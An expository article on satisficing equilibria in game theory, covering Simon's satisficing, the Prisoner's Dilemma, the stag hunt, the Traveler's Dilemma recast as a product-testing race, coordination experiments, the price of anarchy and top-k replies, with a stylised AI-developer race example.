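# Satisficing equilibria: why competitors settle for suboptimal outcomes, and whether the reasoning applies to AI races

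## What does it mean for competitors to settle for a suboptimal outcome?

A satisficing equilibrium is a stable situation in which each competitor takes an action that is good enough, given what the others are doing, but not necessarily the best one available. The economists Pradelski and Tarbush (2026) formally defined the concept in *Satisficing Equilibrium*. It combines the equilibrium that the mathematician John Nash described in 1950, in which everyone does the best they can against everyone else, with "satisficing", the social scientist Herbert Simon's word for choosing an option that is good enough without seeking the best.

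Competitors often stay in a situation that all of them could improve on. Two firms may spend heavily on advertising that mostly cancels out, or launch products with less testing than either would like. Companies that develop artificial intelligence are in a similar situation if all of them would prefer a slower pace but none slows down. Each competitor may already be doing the best it can given what the others do, even though the combined result is worse for everyone. Or each may have found an acceptable option and stopped looking for a better one. In the first case, advice won't help a firm because it has no better option on its own, so only a change in the rewards or an agreement with its rivals will help. In the second, a firm may gain as soon as someone points out an option it missed.

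### Games, best responses and equilibrium

Game theorists describe competition as a game between players, who may be people, firms or states. Each player has a list of possible actions. An action profile lists one action for each player, such as "firm A advertises, firm B does not", and determines the result for everyone. A payoff is a number for how much a player values that result. Pradelski and Tarbush use only the order in which a player ranks results, so a payoff of 8 is better than a payoff of 6, but the size of the gap has no meaning.

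A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best response, so nobody can gain by switching alone. Game theorists call it "pure" when no player chooses at random. Some games have no pure Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, whatever the players choose, at least one of them could have done better by choosing differently.

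In an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching strategies alone, but all the players might gain by switching together. An outcome is inefficient if some other possible outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. The economist Kaushik Basu uses a stricter definition in his Scientific American article *The Traveler's Dilemma*, where an outcome is efficient if it gives the players the highest total earnings.

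### Simon's idea of satisficing

In 1934 and 1935 Simon studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran jointly. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled that the heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's aims but argued continually over how to divide money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. The textbook economic rule is to move money towards whichever activity yields more from the next dollar, until both yield the same. The managers could not apply this rule because nobody had a measure of what a dollar spent on either activity produced. One of them thought of a playground as green space in a crowded city, and the other thought of it as a place where children could play with adult guidance.

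Simon developed the problem in his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)*, traces the concept of satisficing to that book, although the first edition does not use the word. Simon turned the idea into a procedure in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), then used the word "satisfice" in a companion paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956).

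Satisficing starts from an aspiration level, the lowest payoff that the decision maker finds satisfactory. The decision maker examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level. Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and turns down anything less. The aspiration level tends to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, so the search will probably end eventually.

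Simon expected people to choose this way because their knowledge and ability to calculate are limited and searching for options takes effort. A textbook optimiser knows every option, knows or can work out what will follow from each, and can rank all the results on one scale. Simon found no evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complex.

Chess shows how large the calculation can be. Simon looked at two positions from the middle of a game and estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. A player who looks only for a line that clearly wins, and stops after finding one, could examine fewer than 100. The estimate is rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

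Searching takes time because options often arrive one after another or take time to assess. Pradelski and Tarbush consider a player who has *m* options, has time to assess only *m* − *k* + 1 of them, and picks the best of those. That leaves *k* − 1 options unexamined, so at most *k* − 1 can be better than the one chosen. With ten options and time for eight, the player is sure to get one of the best three. The player need not know the chosen option's rank, and may wrongly believe it is the best.

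An economist might object that this is still optimising, once the cost of searching is counted. Simon took the objection seriously and worked out the house sale on that basis. The lowest price the seller should accept on any day equals what they can expect to get by waiting. Suppose the seller has three days and receives one offer a day, which is equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000. On the last day the seller must take whatever comes, worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day they should refuse anything lower. A seller who waits until the second day can therefore expect about $16,667 (the mean of $20,000, $15,000 and the $15,000 expected after refusing $10,000), so on the first day they should refuse anything below that.

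The calculation works only because the seller knows the odds of every future offer. Simon answered the objection by arguing that real sellers do not know these odds. They start with a high price, watch what comes in and adjust. He conceded that in the long run an adjusting aspiration level might lead to the same choices as optimising with search costs included. But a satisficer can reach those choices without knowing the odds.

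Whether satisficing is a failing depends on the setting. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) reviewed more than sixty years of research and found two separate traditions. One studies settings where the options, the possible results and their probabilities are all known, and there satisficing typically does worse than optimising. The other studies settings where nobody can list the possible results in advance, or where nobody can compute the best option, and there satisficing can do better than more complex strategies.

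Business competition often looks more like the second setting, and Simon thought the case for his theory was strongest there, where a few rivals try to outguess one another. He also noted that an organisation can survive on positive profits without maximising them. Where competition is imperfect, a firm can therefore settle for a good enough result and stay in business.

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists can assume people optimise, whether or not they do, so long as the theory predicts well. Herbert Simon answered that many of the successful predictions don't depend on that assumption. For example, buyers usually purchase less of a good when its price rises, but Gary Becker had shown in 1962 that this would also happen under many other decision rules, including irrational ones. Market patterns are therefore weak evidence of how firms or buyers decide, and researchers have to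 observe the decisions themselves to find out.

### Two senses of "suboptimal"

"Suboptimal" can describe an outcome that is inefficient for the group or an action that is not a best response for the individual player. The two meanings are easy to confuse.

Take two firms that each decide whether to advertise. If neither does, each earns 6. If both do, the campaigns mostly cancel out and each earns 4. If only one does, it earns 8 and its rival earns 1.

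| Firm A | Firm B | Payoffs (A, B) | Who plays a best response? | Is the outcome inefficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not advertise | Does not advertise | 6, 6 | Neither | No |
| Advertises | Does not advertise | 8, 1 | Only A | No |
| Does not advertise | Advertises | 1, 8 | Only B | No |
| Advertises | Advertises | 4, 4 | Both | Yes |

Either kind of suboptimality can occur without the other. When both firms advertise, neither has made a mistake, because stopping alone would lower its payoff from 4 to 1. The outcome is still inefficient, because both would earn 6 if neither advertised. When neither advertises, each firm passes up a gain, because advertising alone would raise its payoff from 6 to 8. Yet the outcome is efficient, because no other outcome would make one firm better off without hurting the other.

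In the two rows where only one firm advertises, the firms earn a total of 9, compared with 12 when neither advertises. These outcomes would be inefficient by Basu's test, but they are not under the definition used here, because any change would leave the advertiser worse off.

Both kinds can occur together. Imagine two firms that earn 5 each if their chargers fit each other's devices and nothing otherwise. If they have chosen different designs, either firm could gain by switching alone, and the switch would also benefit its rival.

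The table gives the payoffs but not the reasons for the firms' choices. Two firms that hold back from advertising may be satisficing, meaning that each regards 6 as enough and stops looking for a better payoff. Or they may have a private agreement, or feel that taking the last 2 would be greedy. Pradelski and Tarbush cite the economist Amartya Sen for the point that a person may take the second-best option because of such a norm, even when nothing limits their reasoning.

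Satisficers can just as easily be mistaken for optimisers. Suppose each firm has an aspiration level of 3 and happens to try advertising first. Each earns 4, is satisfied and stops searching. The firms have reached the Nash equilibrium without either looking for a best response, so someone who saw only the two campaigns could not tell them from careful optimisers.

### The testing game

Advertising is a yes-or-no choice, which leaves little room for "good enough". A game with more actions allows finer distinctions. In the testing game, two firms are about to launch similar products. Each chooses how many weeks to test its product first, in whole weeks from 2 to 11, without knowing what the other will choose. The payoffs follow these rules:

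- If both firms choose the same number of weeks, each receives that number.
- If they choose different numbers, both receive the lower number, adjusted by a prize and a penalty: the firm that tested less gets 2 more, and the firm that tested longer gets 2 less.

If both firms test for 9 weeks, each receives 9. If firm A tests for 6 weeks and firm B for 9, the lower number is 6, so A receives 8 and B receives 4. The game has 100 possible action profiles, and a firm's payoff ranges from 0, when it tests for longer than a rival that chose 2 weeks, to 12, when it tests for 10 weeks and its rival for 11.

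The lower number sets the shared benefit because customers judge this kind of product by its weakest example. If one firm's product fails in use, buyers lose confidence in both, and the other firm's extra weeks of testing do not win it back. The firm that reaches the market first gains 2 points, and the slower firm loses 2. These cancel out, so the two payoffs always add up to twice the lower number. Extra testing by the more careful firm therefore doesn't raise the total unless the less careful firm also tests more.

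In this story, testing has no downside except the risk of launching second, and the prize is the same whether a firm is one week ahead or nine. Real markets are rarely this simple, but the simplicity makes it possible to work out every payoff by hand.

This game has the same rules as the Traveler's Dilemma, which Basu devised in 1994. In the version he tells in Scientific American, an airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travellers, Lucy and Pete. The manager does not know what the antiques are worth, so he asks each traveller to write down a price from $2 to $100 without consulting the other. If they write the same price, he pays each of them that amount. If the prices differ, he pays each the lower price, adding $2 for the traveller who wrote it and subtracting $2 for the other. For example, if Lucy writes $46 and Pete writes $100, Lucy gets $48 and Pete gets $44.

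Pradelski and Tarbush cut the range to the ten numbers from 2 to 11, mainly to make the game easier to compare with others of that size, and the testing game uses the same numbers. Basu meant the game to challenge the usual account of rational choice, since its only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose 2, but most people choose much higher numbers. He also thought it resembled arms races, and noted that other theorists had tried to extend it to firms that undercut each other's prices.

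## How can players who each do their best end up worse off together?

Two firms earn 4 each if both advertise, but would earn 6 each if neither did. Game theorists call a game with this pattern of payoffs a Prisoner's Dilemma, after a story in which the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess they serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

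By advertising, a firm earns 8 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 4 instead of 1 if its rival advertises too. Advertising is therefore a dominant action, meaning that it pays a firm more whatever its rival does, and the game's only Nash equilibrium is for both firms to advertise.

Competitors can also end up in an inefficient equilibrium because they doubt that their rivals will choose a better one, or because they don't bear the harm they cause others. These causes need different remedies.

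### Undercutting in the testing game

The testing game has no dominant action. Testing for 2 weeks is the best response to a rival that tests for 2 or 3 weeks. Against a rival that tests for 11 weeks it earns only 4, while testing for 10 weeks earns 12. But each firm still does best by testing slightly less than its rival. Suppose both plan to test for 11 weeks, then take turns switching to a best response:

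| Move | Weeks (A, B) | Payoffs (A, B) | Gain to the firm that moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting plan | 11, 11 | 11, 11 | – |
| A cuts to 10 | 10, 11 | 12, 8 | 1 |
| B cuts to 9 | 10, 9 | 7, 11 | 3 |
| A cuts to 8 | 8, 9 | 10, 6 | 3 |
| B, A, B and A cut to 7, 6, 5 and 4 in turn | 4, 5 | 6, 2 | 3 each time |
| B cuts to 3 | 4, 3 | 1, 5 | 3 |
| A cuts to 2 | 2, 3 | 4, 0 | 3 |
| B cuts to 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |

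Every move benefits the firm that makes it, yet both firms end up with 2 instead of 11.

No other pair of choices is a pure Nash equilibrium. If the firms choose different numbers of weeks, the one that tests longer can gain 2 by matching the other. If they choose the same number above 2, either can gain 1 by testing a week less. If both choose 2 weeks, neither can go lower, and testing longer would reduce a firm's payoff from 2 to 0.

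The firms choose at the same time, so the undercutting may happen only in their reasoning. Testing for 10 weeks is never worse than testing for 11, and it is better if the rival chooses 10 or 11. A firm can therefore rule out 11. If it expects its rival to do the same, it can rule out 10 for the same reason, and so on until only 2 is left. This takes eight rounds of reasoning about what the other firm will rule out, whereas the Prisoner's Dilemma takes none.

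A smaller prize for launching first would not necessarily help. Veconlab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game*, an introduction to a classroom version, points out that the predicted result does not depend on the size of the reward and penalty. When players choose whole numbers, this holds for any prize above 1, because a player who tests one week less than the rival gives up 1 and wins the prize.

### Failing to coordinate

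In a stag hunt, the good outcome is also an equilibrium, but players may not reach it. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's 1755 description of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all work together, but can each catch a rabbit alone. Carlsson and van Damme (1991), in *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games*, define it as a game with a safe action, whose payoff is the same whatever the others do, and a risky one, whose payoff rises as more players choose it.

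Suppose two developers of a new technology, such as AI, must each choose between racing and restraint. A developer that races gets a payoff of 3 whatever the other does. A developer that shows restraint gets 4 if the other does too, and 0 if the other races.

| | Other shows restraint | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint pays** | 4 | 0 |
| **Racing pays** | 3 | 3 |

Mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium, since switching to racing would lower a developer's payoff from 4 to 3. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, since switching to restraint would lower it from 3 to 0. A developer's best choice depends on the probability *p* that the other shows restraint. Restraint has an average payoff of 4*p* and racing has a payoff of 3 either way, so restraint is at least as good only when *p* is 75% or more. If each developer puts the chance at 70%, both will race, although both would prefer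 mutual restraint.

Game theorists compare such equilibria in two ways. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than the other does, as mutual restraint does here. In a two-player game like this one, an equilibrium is risk dominant if its action has the higher average payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. Against that opponent, restraint averages 2 and racing averages 3, so mutual racing is risk dominant. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed this theory in 1988, gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi later gave priority to risk dominance.

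Experiments show how much the risk matters. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 students play a "minimum-effort" game. In each of ten rounds, every student chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Students earned $1.30 each if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents each if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

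A player's best response is always to match the lowest effort among the others, so the game has seven pure Nash equilibria, one for each effort level. Everyone does best when all choose 7. But in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2011), the lowest effort was never above 4 in any of the seven groups, and in two groups it was 1 in every round. By the tenth round, 72% of the students were choosing 1.

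The students seem to have understood the game. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that when the experimenters made effort free, which removed the risk of choosing 7, 84% chose 7 in the first round and 96% did by the fifth. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% of the students dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds. Crawford attributes the failure to strategic uncertainty, or not knowing what the other players will do.

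This uncertainty is a much bigger problem in larger groups. Suppose a student expects the others to choose independently between 7 and 1. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains the student 60 cents if all the others choose 7 and loses 60 cents otherwise, so it is worthwhile if there is at least a 50% chance that they all choose 7. A student in a pair therefore needs to be only 50% confident that the other will choose 7, while a student in a group of 15 needs to be about 95% confident in each of the other 14.

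Pairs did much better in the experiment, at least when the partners stayed together. *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency* (Camerer and Knez, 2000) reports that only one of 14 such pairs began with both players at 7, but 12 had got there by the seventh round. Crawford found no clear trend when the experimenters changed the pairings every round. In a lasting pair, a player can choose a high effort to encourage the partner to follow, which makes little sense with a partner who is about to leave. Even one extra player makes a difference. In an earlier experiment by Camerer and Knez, only 4 of 20 groups of three reached the best equilibrium in five rounds.

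More practice may not help either. A 1998 experiment suggested that it would, since five of six groups coordinated on the best equilibrium over 90 rounds, compared with one of six over 10 rounds. *Do we all coordinate in the long run?* (Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe, 2023) reports a larger test with 78 groups of four. Three of 38 groups succeeded when they played 10 rounds, and four of 40 when they played 50. Making the stakes five times larger made no difference. High effort was less attractive in this version, because the gain from choosing 7 instead of 1 if everyone chose 7 was only half the loss if someone chose 1. That may partly explain the low success rate, but not why 40 more rounds brought so little improvement.

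### Harm that nobody pays for

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou described how drivers can make each other worse off by using the same road. Suppose many drivers must travel from a suburb to a station. A wide road always takes one hour. A narrow road takes a fraction of an hour equal to the share of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do.

Whenever some drivers use the wide road, the narrow one takes less than an hour, so any driver on the wide road would save time by switching. In equilibrium everyone takes the narrow road, and every trip lasts an hour. If the drivers split evenly, those on the wide road would still take an hour, but those on the narrow road would take only 30 minutes. The average would fall to 45 minutes without making anyone's trip longer.

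Each driver considers only their own time, so the drivers don't reach this split. Suppose there are 100 drivers and 80 already use the narrow road. If one more driver switches to it, that driver's trip takes 0.81 hours instead of one hour, about 11 minutes less. But the switch adds 0.01 hours to each of the other 80 trips on that road, or 48 minutes in total.

The price of anarchy measures how much worse off such behaviour leaves a group. It is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For Pigou's roads, where the cost is travel time, it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that it never exceeds 4/3 in a road network of any size or shape if travel times rise in a straight line with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the flow.

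The 4/3 limit depends on both conditions. If the narrow road stays fast until it is nearly full and then slows sharply, the loss can be much larger. For example, if its travel time is the tenth power of the share of drivers using it, the price of anarchy is about 3.5, and steeper curves can raise it without limit. If each traveller is a sizeable part of the traffic, like a large firm in a small market, the upper limit with straight-line travel times rises to 2.5.

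The same idea applies to payoffs if it makes sense to add them up. In the testing game, the best total is 22 and the equilibrium total is 4, so the firms could together earn 5.5 times as much as they do in equilibrium.

The three causes overlap. An advertiser gains 2 by taking 5 from a rival that holds back, so the Prisoner's Dilemma also involves uncompensated harm. In Pigou's example, though, each driver's choice does very little harm to each of many strangers, who would find it hard to make an agreement or to punish anyone who broke it.

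### Why the remedies differ

Assurance can solve a stag hunt. If one developer becomes 90% sure that the other will show restraint, its expected payoff is 3.6 from restraint and 3 from racing. An agreement can then hold without penalties, because neither developer gains by breaking it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, assurance that a rival will cooperate does not give a firm a reason to cooperate if the two meet only once. A firm that learns its rival will not advertise earns 8 by advertising and only 6 by holding back. Likewise, in the testing game, a firm certain its rival will test for 11 weeks does best by testing for 10.

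Assurance also has to be convincing, especially in a large group. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit gave players in a minimum-effort game a sheet telling them to choose the highest effort. In groups that stayed together, this ended the coordination failure only when someone also read the message aloud, so that all the players knew everyone had heard it. Groups whose members changed from round to round also needed a bonus. Camerer and Knez describe another experiment in which a randomly chosen leader urged groups of eight to ten people to choose high numbers, but those groups still failed.

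Escaping a Prisoner's Dilemma requires a change in the payoffs. A fine on advertising would change them, but the result depends on its size. A fine of more than 3 makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. With a fine of 2.5, a firm whose rival holds back earns 5.5 by advertising and 6 by holding back. If the rival advertises, the firm earns 1.5 by advertising too and only 1 by holding back. The game then has two equilibria, one where both firms hold back and one where both advertise, so the firms face a coordination problem, and assurance that the other will hold back becomes useful.

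Camerer and Knez illustrate the same change with a game in which each player gets 5 if both cooperate. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if a player who defects against a cooperator gets 8, and a coordination game if that player gets 2. They suggest that small firms often resemble the coordination game, because colleagues care about one another and notice who isn't helping. Both restraints weaken as a firm grows.

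The testing game can change in the same way. If the prize and penalty were half a point instead of 2, a firm that tested a week less than its rival would lose more than it gained. Each firm would do best by matching the other. Every number of weeks from 2 to 11 would then be an equilibrium, and the firms would only need to agree on 11.

A toll can make each of Pigou's drivers pay for the delay they cause. If the narrow road has a toll that drivers value at half an hour, half of them will use it. Every driver still bears the equivalent of an hour, either all in time or half in time and half in money. The whole gain goes to whoever collects the toll, so drivers benefit only if they get some of it back. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* presents a way to lower the worst-case ratio below 4/3 without tolls, by slowing some roads.

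### What repetition adds

Players who expect to meet again can reward or punish each other later. Suppose two firms decide every year whether to advertise. Both hold back until one of them advertises, and after that both advertise every year. The firm that advertises first earns 8 instead of 6 that year, then 4 instead of 6 in every later year.

Whether holding back is worthwhile depends on how much the firm cares about the future. Let *d* be the value today of one unit of payoff next year. By not holding back, the firm gains 2 now and loses 2 a year from next year on, a loss worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today. Holding back is therefore at least as good whenever *d* is 1/2 or more. In a testing game repeated in the same way, a firm that cuts from 11 weeks to 10 gains 1 now and loses 9 in every later round, so holding back is at least as good whenever *d* is 0.1 or more.

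The folk theorem generalises this result. In the version that Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, players can sustain any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them. That lowest payoff is 4 in the advertising game and 2 in the testing game. The punishments need not last forever. With two players, each can hold the other's payoff down for a set number of rounds before both return to the original pattern. If either player breaks off early, the punishment starts again.

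The theorem has several conditions:

- **Patience:** The players must care enough about later rounds.
- **No known last round:** In the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma nobody can punish a defector, so both defect. Since that is certain, a threat in the round before has no force either, and cooperation unravels back to the start. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small chance that a player is not purely self-interested can restore cooperation for most of a long game.
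- **Separate punishments and rewards:** With three or more players, it is enough that their payoffs can vary independently. If everyone always receives the same payoff, the group cannot punish one player without punishing all of them.
- **Visible actions:** Players must be able to see what the others did.

The last condition is hard to meet, because firms often see only results. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, extended the theorem to such cases. Their central requirement is that the public results let players tell one player's deviation from another's, at least statistically. The requirement fails if two firms see only that customers have lost confidence, and this looks the same whichever firm cut its testing.

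Even when every condition holds, the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Advertising every year remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the firms again have to coordinate. Suppose *d* is 0.8 and each firm either always advertises or holds back until its rival advertises. Against a rival that starts by holding back, holding back averages 6 a year and always advertising averages 4.8, with later years counting for less. Against a rival that always advertises, holding back averages 3.4 and always advertising averages 4. Repetition has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. Holding back is worthwhile if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the rival will do the same.

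A shared history can provide some of that confidence. Camerer and Knez had pairs play a minimum-effort game and then a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Among players who had coordinated on the highest effort, 71% then chose the most cooperative action. Only 15% did so when they played a Prisoner's Dilemma for the first time, and 30% at the start of a second one. The effect largely disappeared when the actions were numbered differently in the two games, which suggests that players were relying on the precedent, though pairs that coordinated well may also have been more cooperative from the outset.

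## What is an equilibrium among players who accept a good enough action?

In all the equilibria described so far, every player chooses a best reply to what the others do. Pradelski and Tarbush relax this requirement. In a satisficing equilibrium, each player chooses one of their *k* best replies, where *k* is a whole number and a higher *k* means the player is more easily satisfied. A player with a *k* of 1 accepts only the best reply, while a player with a *k* of 3 also accepts the second and third best.

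### Ranking a player's replies

To find the rank of a player's action, keep the other players' actions fixed, count how many of the player's own actions would do strictly better, and add one. In symbols, the rank of player *i*'s action in the action profile **a** is:

rank<sub>i</sub>(**a**) = 1 + |{x ∈ A<sub>i</sub> : (x, **a**<sub>−i</sub>) ≻<sub>i</sub> **a**}|

A<sub>i</sub> is the set of actions open to player *i*, **a**<sub>−i</sub> is the other players' actions, and ≻<sub>i</sub> means that player *i* prefers the profile on the left. The vertical bars denote the number of actions that meet the condition. The profile is a satisficing equilibrium if every player's rank is at most that player's *k*.

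In the testing game, suppose both firms test for 11 weeks. Firm A's options against a rival that tests for 11 weeks are:

| Weeks A tests | A's payoff | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 1 |
| 11 | 11 | 2 |
| 9 | 11 | 2 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 |
| 7 | 9 | 5 |
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |

Only one option, 10 weeks, has a higher payoff than 11 weeks, so 11 weeks has a rank of 1 + 1 = 2. The same is true for Firm B, so (11, 11) is a satisficing equilibrium when both firms have a *k* of 2, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

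When *k* is 1 for everyone, no player may have a strictly better action, so only pure Nash equilibria qualify. Raising *k* can only add equilibria, because an action among a player's best two is also among the best three. The testing game has one satisficing equilibrium when *k* is 1, 14 when it is 2 and 18 when it is 3. When *k* is 10, all 100 profiles qualify.

Only the ranking of payoffs counts. If testing for 10 weeks against a rival's 11 paid 1,000 instead of 12, testing for 11 weeks would still rank second. A definition based on the size of payoffs would treat the two cases differently. Using rankings makes the concept easy to apply, since nobody has to measure how strongly a firm prefers one result to another. But it also means that a firm can count as satisfied however much it gives up.

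Among players who accept a good enough action, a situation can be an equilibrium even if one of them could gain by leaving it. In Pradelski and Tarbush's test, all the players announce their actions at the same moment. If each concludes that their own action is good enough given what the others announced, nobody wants to reconsider, and the situation is an equilibrium. Two firms that reason this way could agree to test for 11 weeks and keep the agreement without penalties, whereas two optimisers would each break it.

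### The testing game when second best is enough

When both firms have a *k* of 2, there are 14 satisficing equilibria. In ten of them, the firms test for the same number of weeks, from (2, 2) to (11, 11). The other four are (2, 3), (3, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 2).

When both firms test for the same number of weeks above two, each could do better only by testing for one week less, so its choice is its second best. The pair (2, 2) is the Nash equilibrium.

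The four unequal pairs depend on ties. Against a rival that tests for 2 weeks, testing for any longer gives a payoff of 0, so all nine longer options tie for second place. Most of these pairs are still not equilibria, because the rival must also find 2 weeks good enough. Two weeks is the best reply to 3 weeks and ties for second against 4, but it ranks fourth against 5.

At (2, 3), one firm gets 4 and the other gets 0. The firm that gets 0 is playing a second-best reply, even though 0 is the lowest payoff in the game. A high rank means only that few alternatives were better, and sometimes all the alternatives are poor.

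Players may also have different values of *k*. If firm A accepts only its best reply and firm B accepts its best two, the only satisficing equilibria are (2, 2) and (2, 3), with A's choice listed first. Whenever B tests for more than 2 weeks, A tests for one week less, and B's choice is then among its best two only if A tests for 2 weeks. Long testing can therefore last only if both firms will pass up the gain from undercutting.

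### Why a player might stop at a top-*k* reply

Barberà, de Clippel and colleagues (2019), in *Order-k Rationality*, studied the same rule for one person choosing alone. They proved that several quite different ways of choosing are impossible to tell apart if an observer sees only which options were available and which one the person took. With ten options and a *k* of 2, these include:

- Consider at least nine of the ten options and take the best of those.
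- Go through the options in some order and take the first that is among the best two.
- Look at eight options, then keep looking until one beats the best of those eight. If neither of the last two does, go back to the best of the eight.

Each procedure ends at one of the best two options, and which one depends on the order in which the options turn up. The same holds for other values of *k*, with the numbers adjusted. A theorist can therefore work with *k* without knowing which procedure a player uses.

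The second procedure is close to Simon's account of selling a house, but the standard is relative to what is available, so the chooser must have some idea of the options before finding them. An employer, for instance, may know what kinds of applicants a given wage attracts but still have to read the files to find the good ones. Barberà and colleagues think a relative standard is often more realistic than a fixed one, since a job seeker may accept a lower wage in a recession than in a boom.

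An observer who knows the order of the search can learn more. If someone using the second procedure takes the sixth option, none of the first five was among the best two. Someone using the first procedure might have overlooked a better option among those five.

In the testing game, for example, a firm that expects its rival to test for 11 weeks might consider every option except 10 weeks, perhaps because its managers plan around a fixed release calendar. The best payoff it can find is 11, from testing for 11 weeks. The managers have compared nine options correctly and may sincerely say they chose the best one, but they would switch if someone pointed out the 10-week option.

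Other players know about the better option and decline it. Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can judge whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's aims or values. For example, a guest who thinks it greedy to take the largest slice of cake will take the small slice when offered a small and a medium one. If the host adds a large slice, the guest will take the medium one. The guest seems to have changed their mind about the first two slices, but has followed the same norm both times. A firm with a similar norm against undercutting its rivals would keep its price even if someone pointed out that it could gain by lowering it.

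Sen's guest differs from a top-two chooser, however, because the guest never takes the best option. Two firms that always chose a second-ranked reply would reject (2, 2), where both have their best reply, along with (2, 3) and (3, 2). A Nash equilibrium is always a satisficing equilibrium, but it may not be an equilibrium for players who refuse to take the best. Barberà and colleagues also found that it is quick to check whether a record of choices fits the top-two rule, while checking for the rule of always taking the second best is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large record.

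A firm can look like a satisficer even when everyone inside it optimises. Barberà and colleagues give the example of one party drawing up a shortlist and another picking from it. Suppose a firm's engineers send nine of ten possible plans to the board. The engineers can leave out only one plan, so the board picks either its favourite or, if that is missing, its second choice. The result is whichever of those two the engineers prefer. Judged by the board's preferences, the firm has a *k* of 2.

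### Two games with no pure Nash equilibrium

The testing game already has a Nash equilibrium, and more outcomes become equilibria when players accept a second-best reply. Some other games have no pure Nash equilibrium.

Arad and Rubinstein's *The 11-20 Money Request Game* (2012) describes a game in which two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. Each gets what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

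The best reply to any request above 11 is to ask for one shekel less. The best reply to 11 is 20, because undercutting is impossible. Best replies therefore cycle from 20 down to 11 and back to 20, so in every profile at least one player could do better.

The second-best replies are much more stable. Against any request above 11, asking for 20 is the best a player can do without winning the bonus, so it always ranks second. These are some of the profiles:

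| Requests | Payoffs | Ranks | Smallest *k* that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| 19, 20 | 39, 20 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 19, 19 | 19, 19 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| 18, 19 | 38, 19 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| 18, 20 | 18, 20 | 3, 2 | 3 |
| 15, 16 | 35, 16 | 1, 6 | 6 |

When *k* is 2, only (20, 20), (19, 20) and (20, 19) qualify. A player who asks for 20 while the other asks for 19 could do better only by asking for 18, and is content with 20.

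The game does have a Nash equilibrium if the players choose at random. A player will mix several requests only if each pays the same on average, and asking for 20 always pays 20. Asking for 19 pays 19 plus a bonus of 20 if the other player asks for 20, so the chance of that must be 5%. By the same reasoning, the chances of 19, 18, 17 and 16 must be 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, which leaves 25% for 15. Half of all requests are therefore for 15 or 16. Two players who are content with their second-best reply never ask for less than 19.

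However, a request of 19 may have another explanation. A player may guess that the other will ask for 20 and reply to that guess, without considering what the other player expects. Economists call this level-*k* reasoning, where *k* is the number of steps a player takes in thinking about an opponent. In satisficing equilibrium, *k* is instead the number of acceptable replies. A level-*k* player finds the best reply to a mistaken guess, but a satisficer may know exactly what the other player will do and still not choose the best reply.

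Pradelski and Tarbush designed the Halving game to separate the two ideas. Two players each ask for between 1 and 10 marbles and normally get what they ask for. But a player who asks for half of the other's request, rounded down, gets 11 marbles and leaves the other with none. Also, if one player asks for 1 and the other asks for more than 5, they get 1 and 4 respectively.

The best reply to a request for 10 is 5. The best reply to 5 is 2, the best reply to 2 is 1, and the best reply to 1 is 5 again. From any starting point, best replies lead into this cycle, so there is no pure Nash equilibrium.

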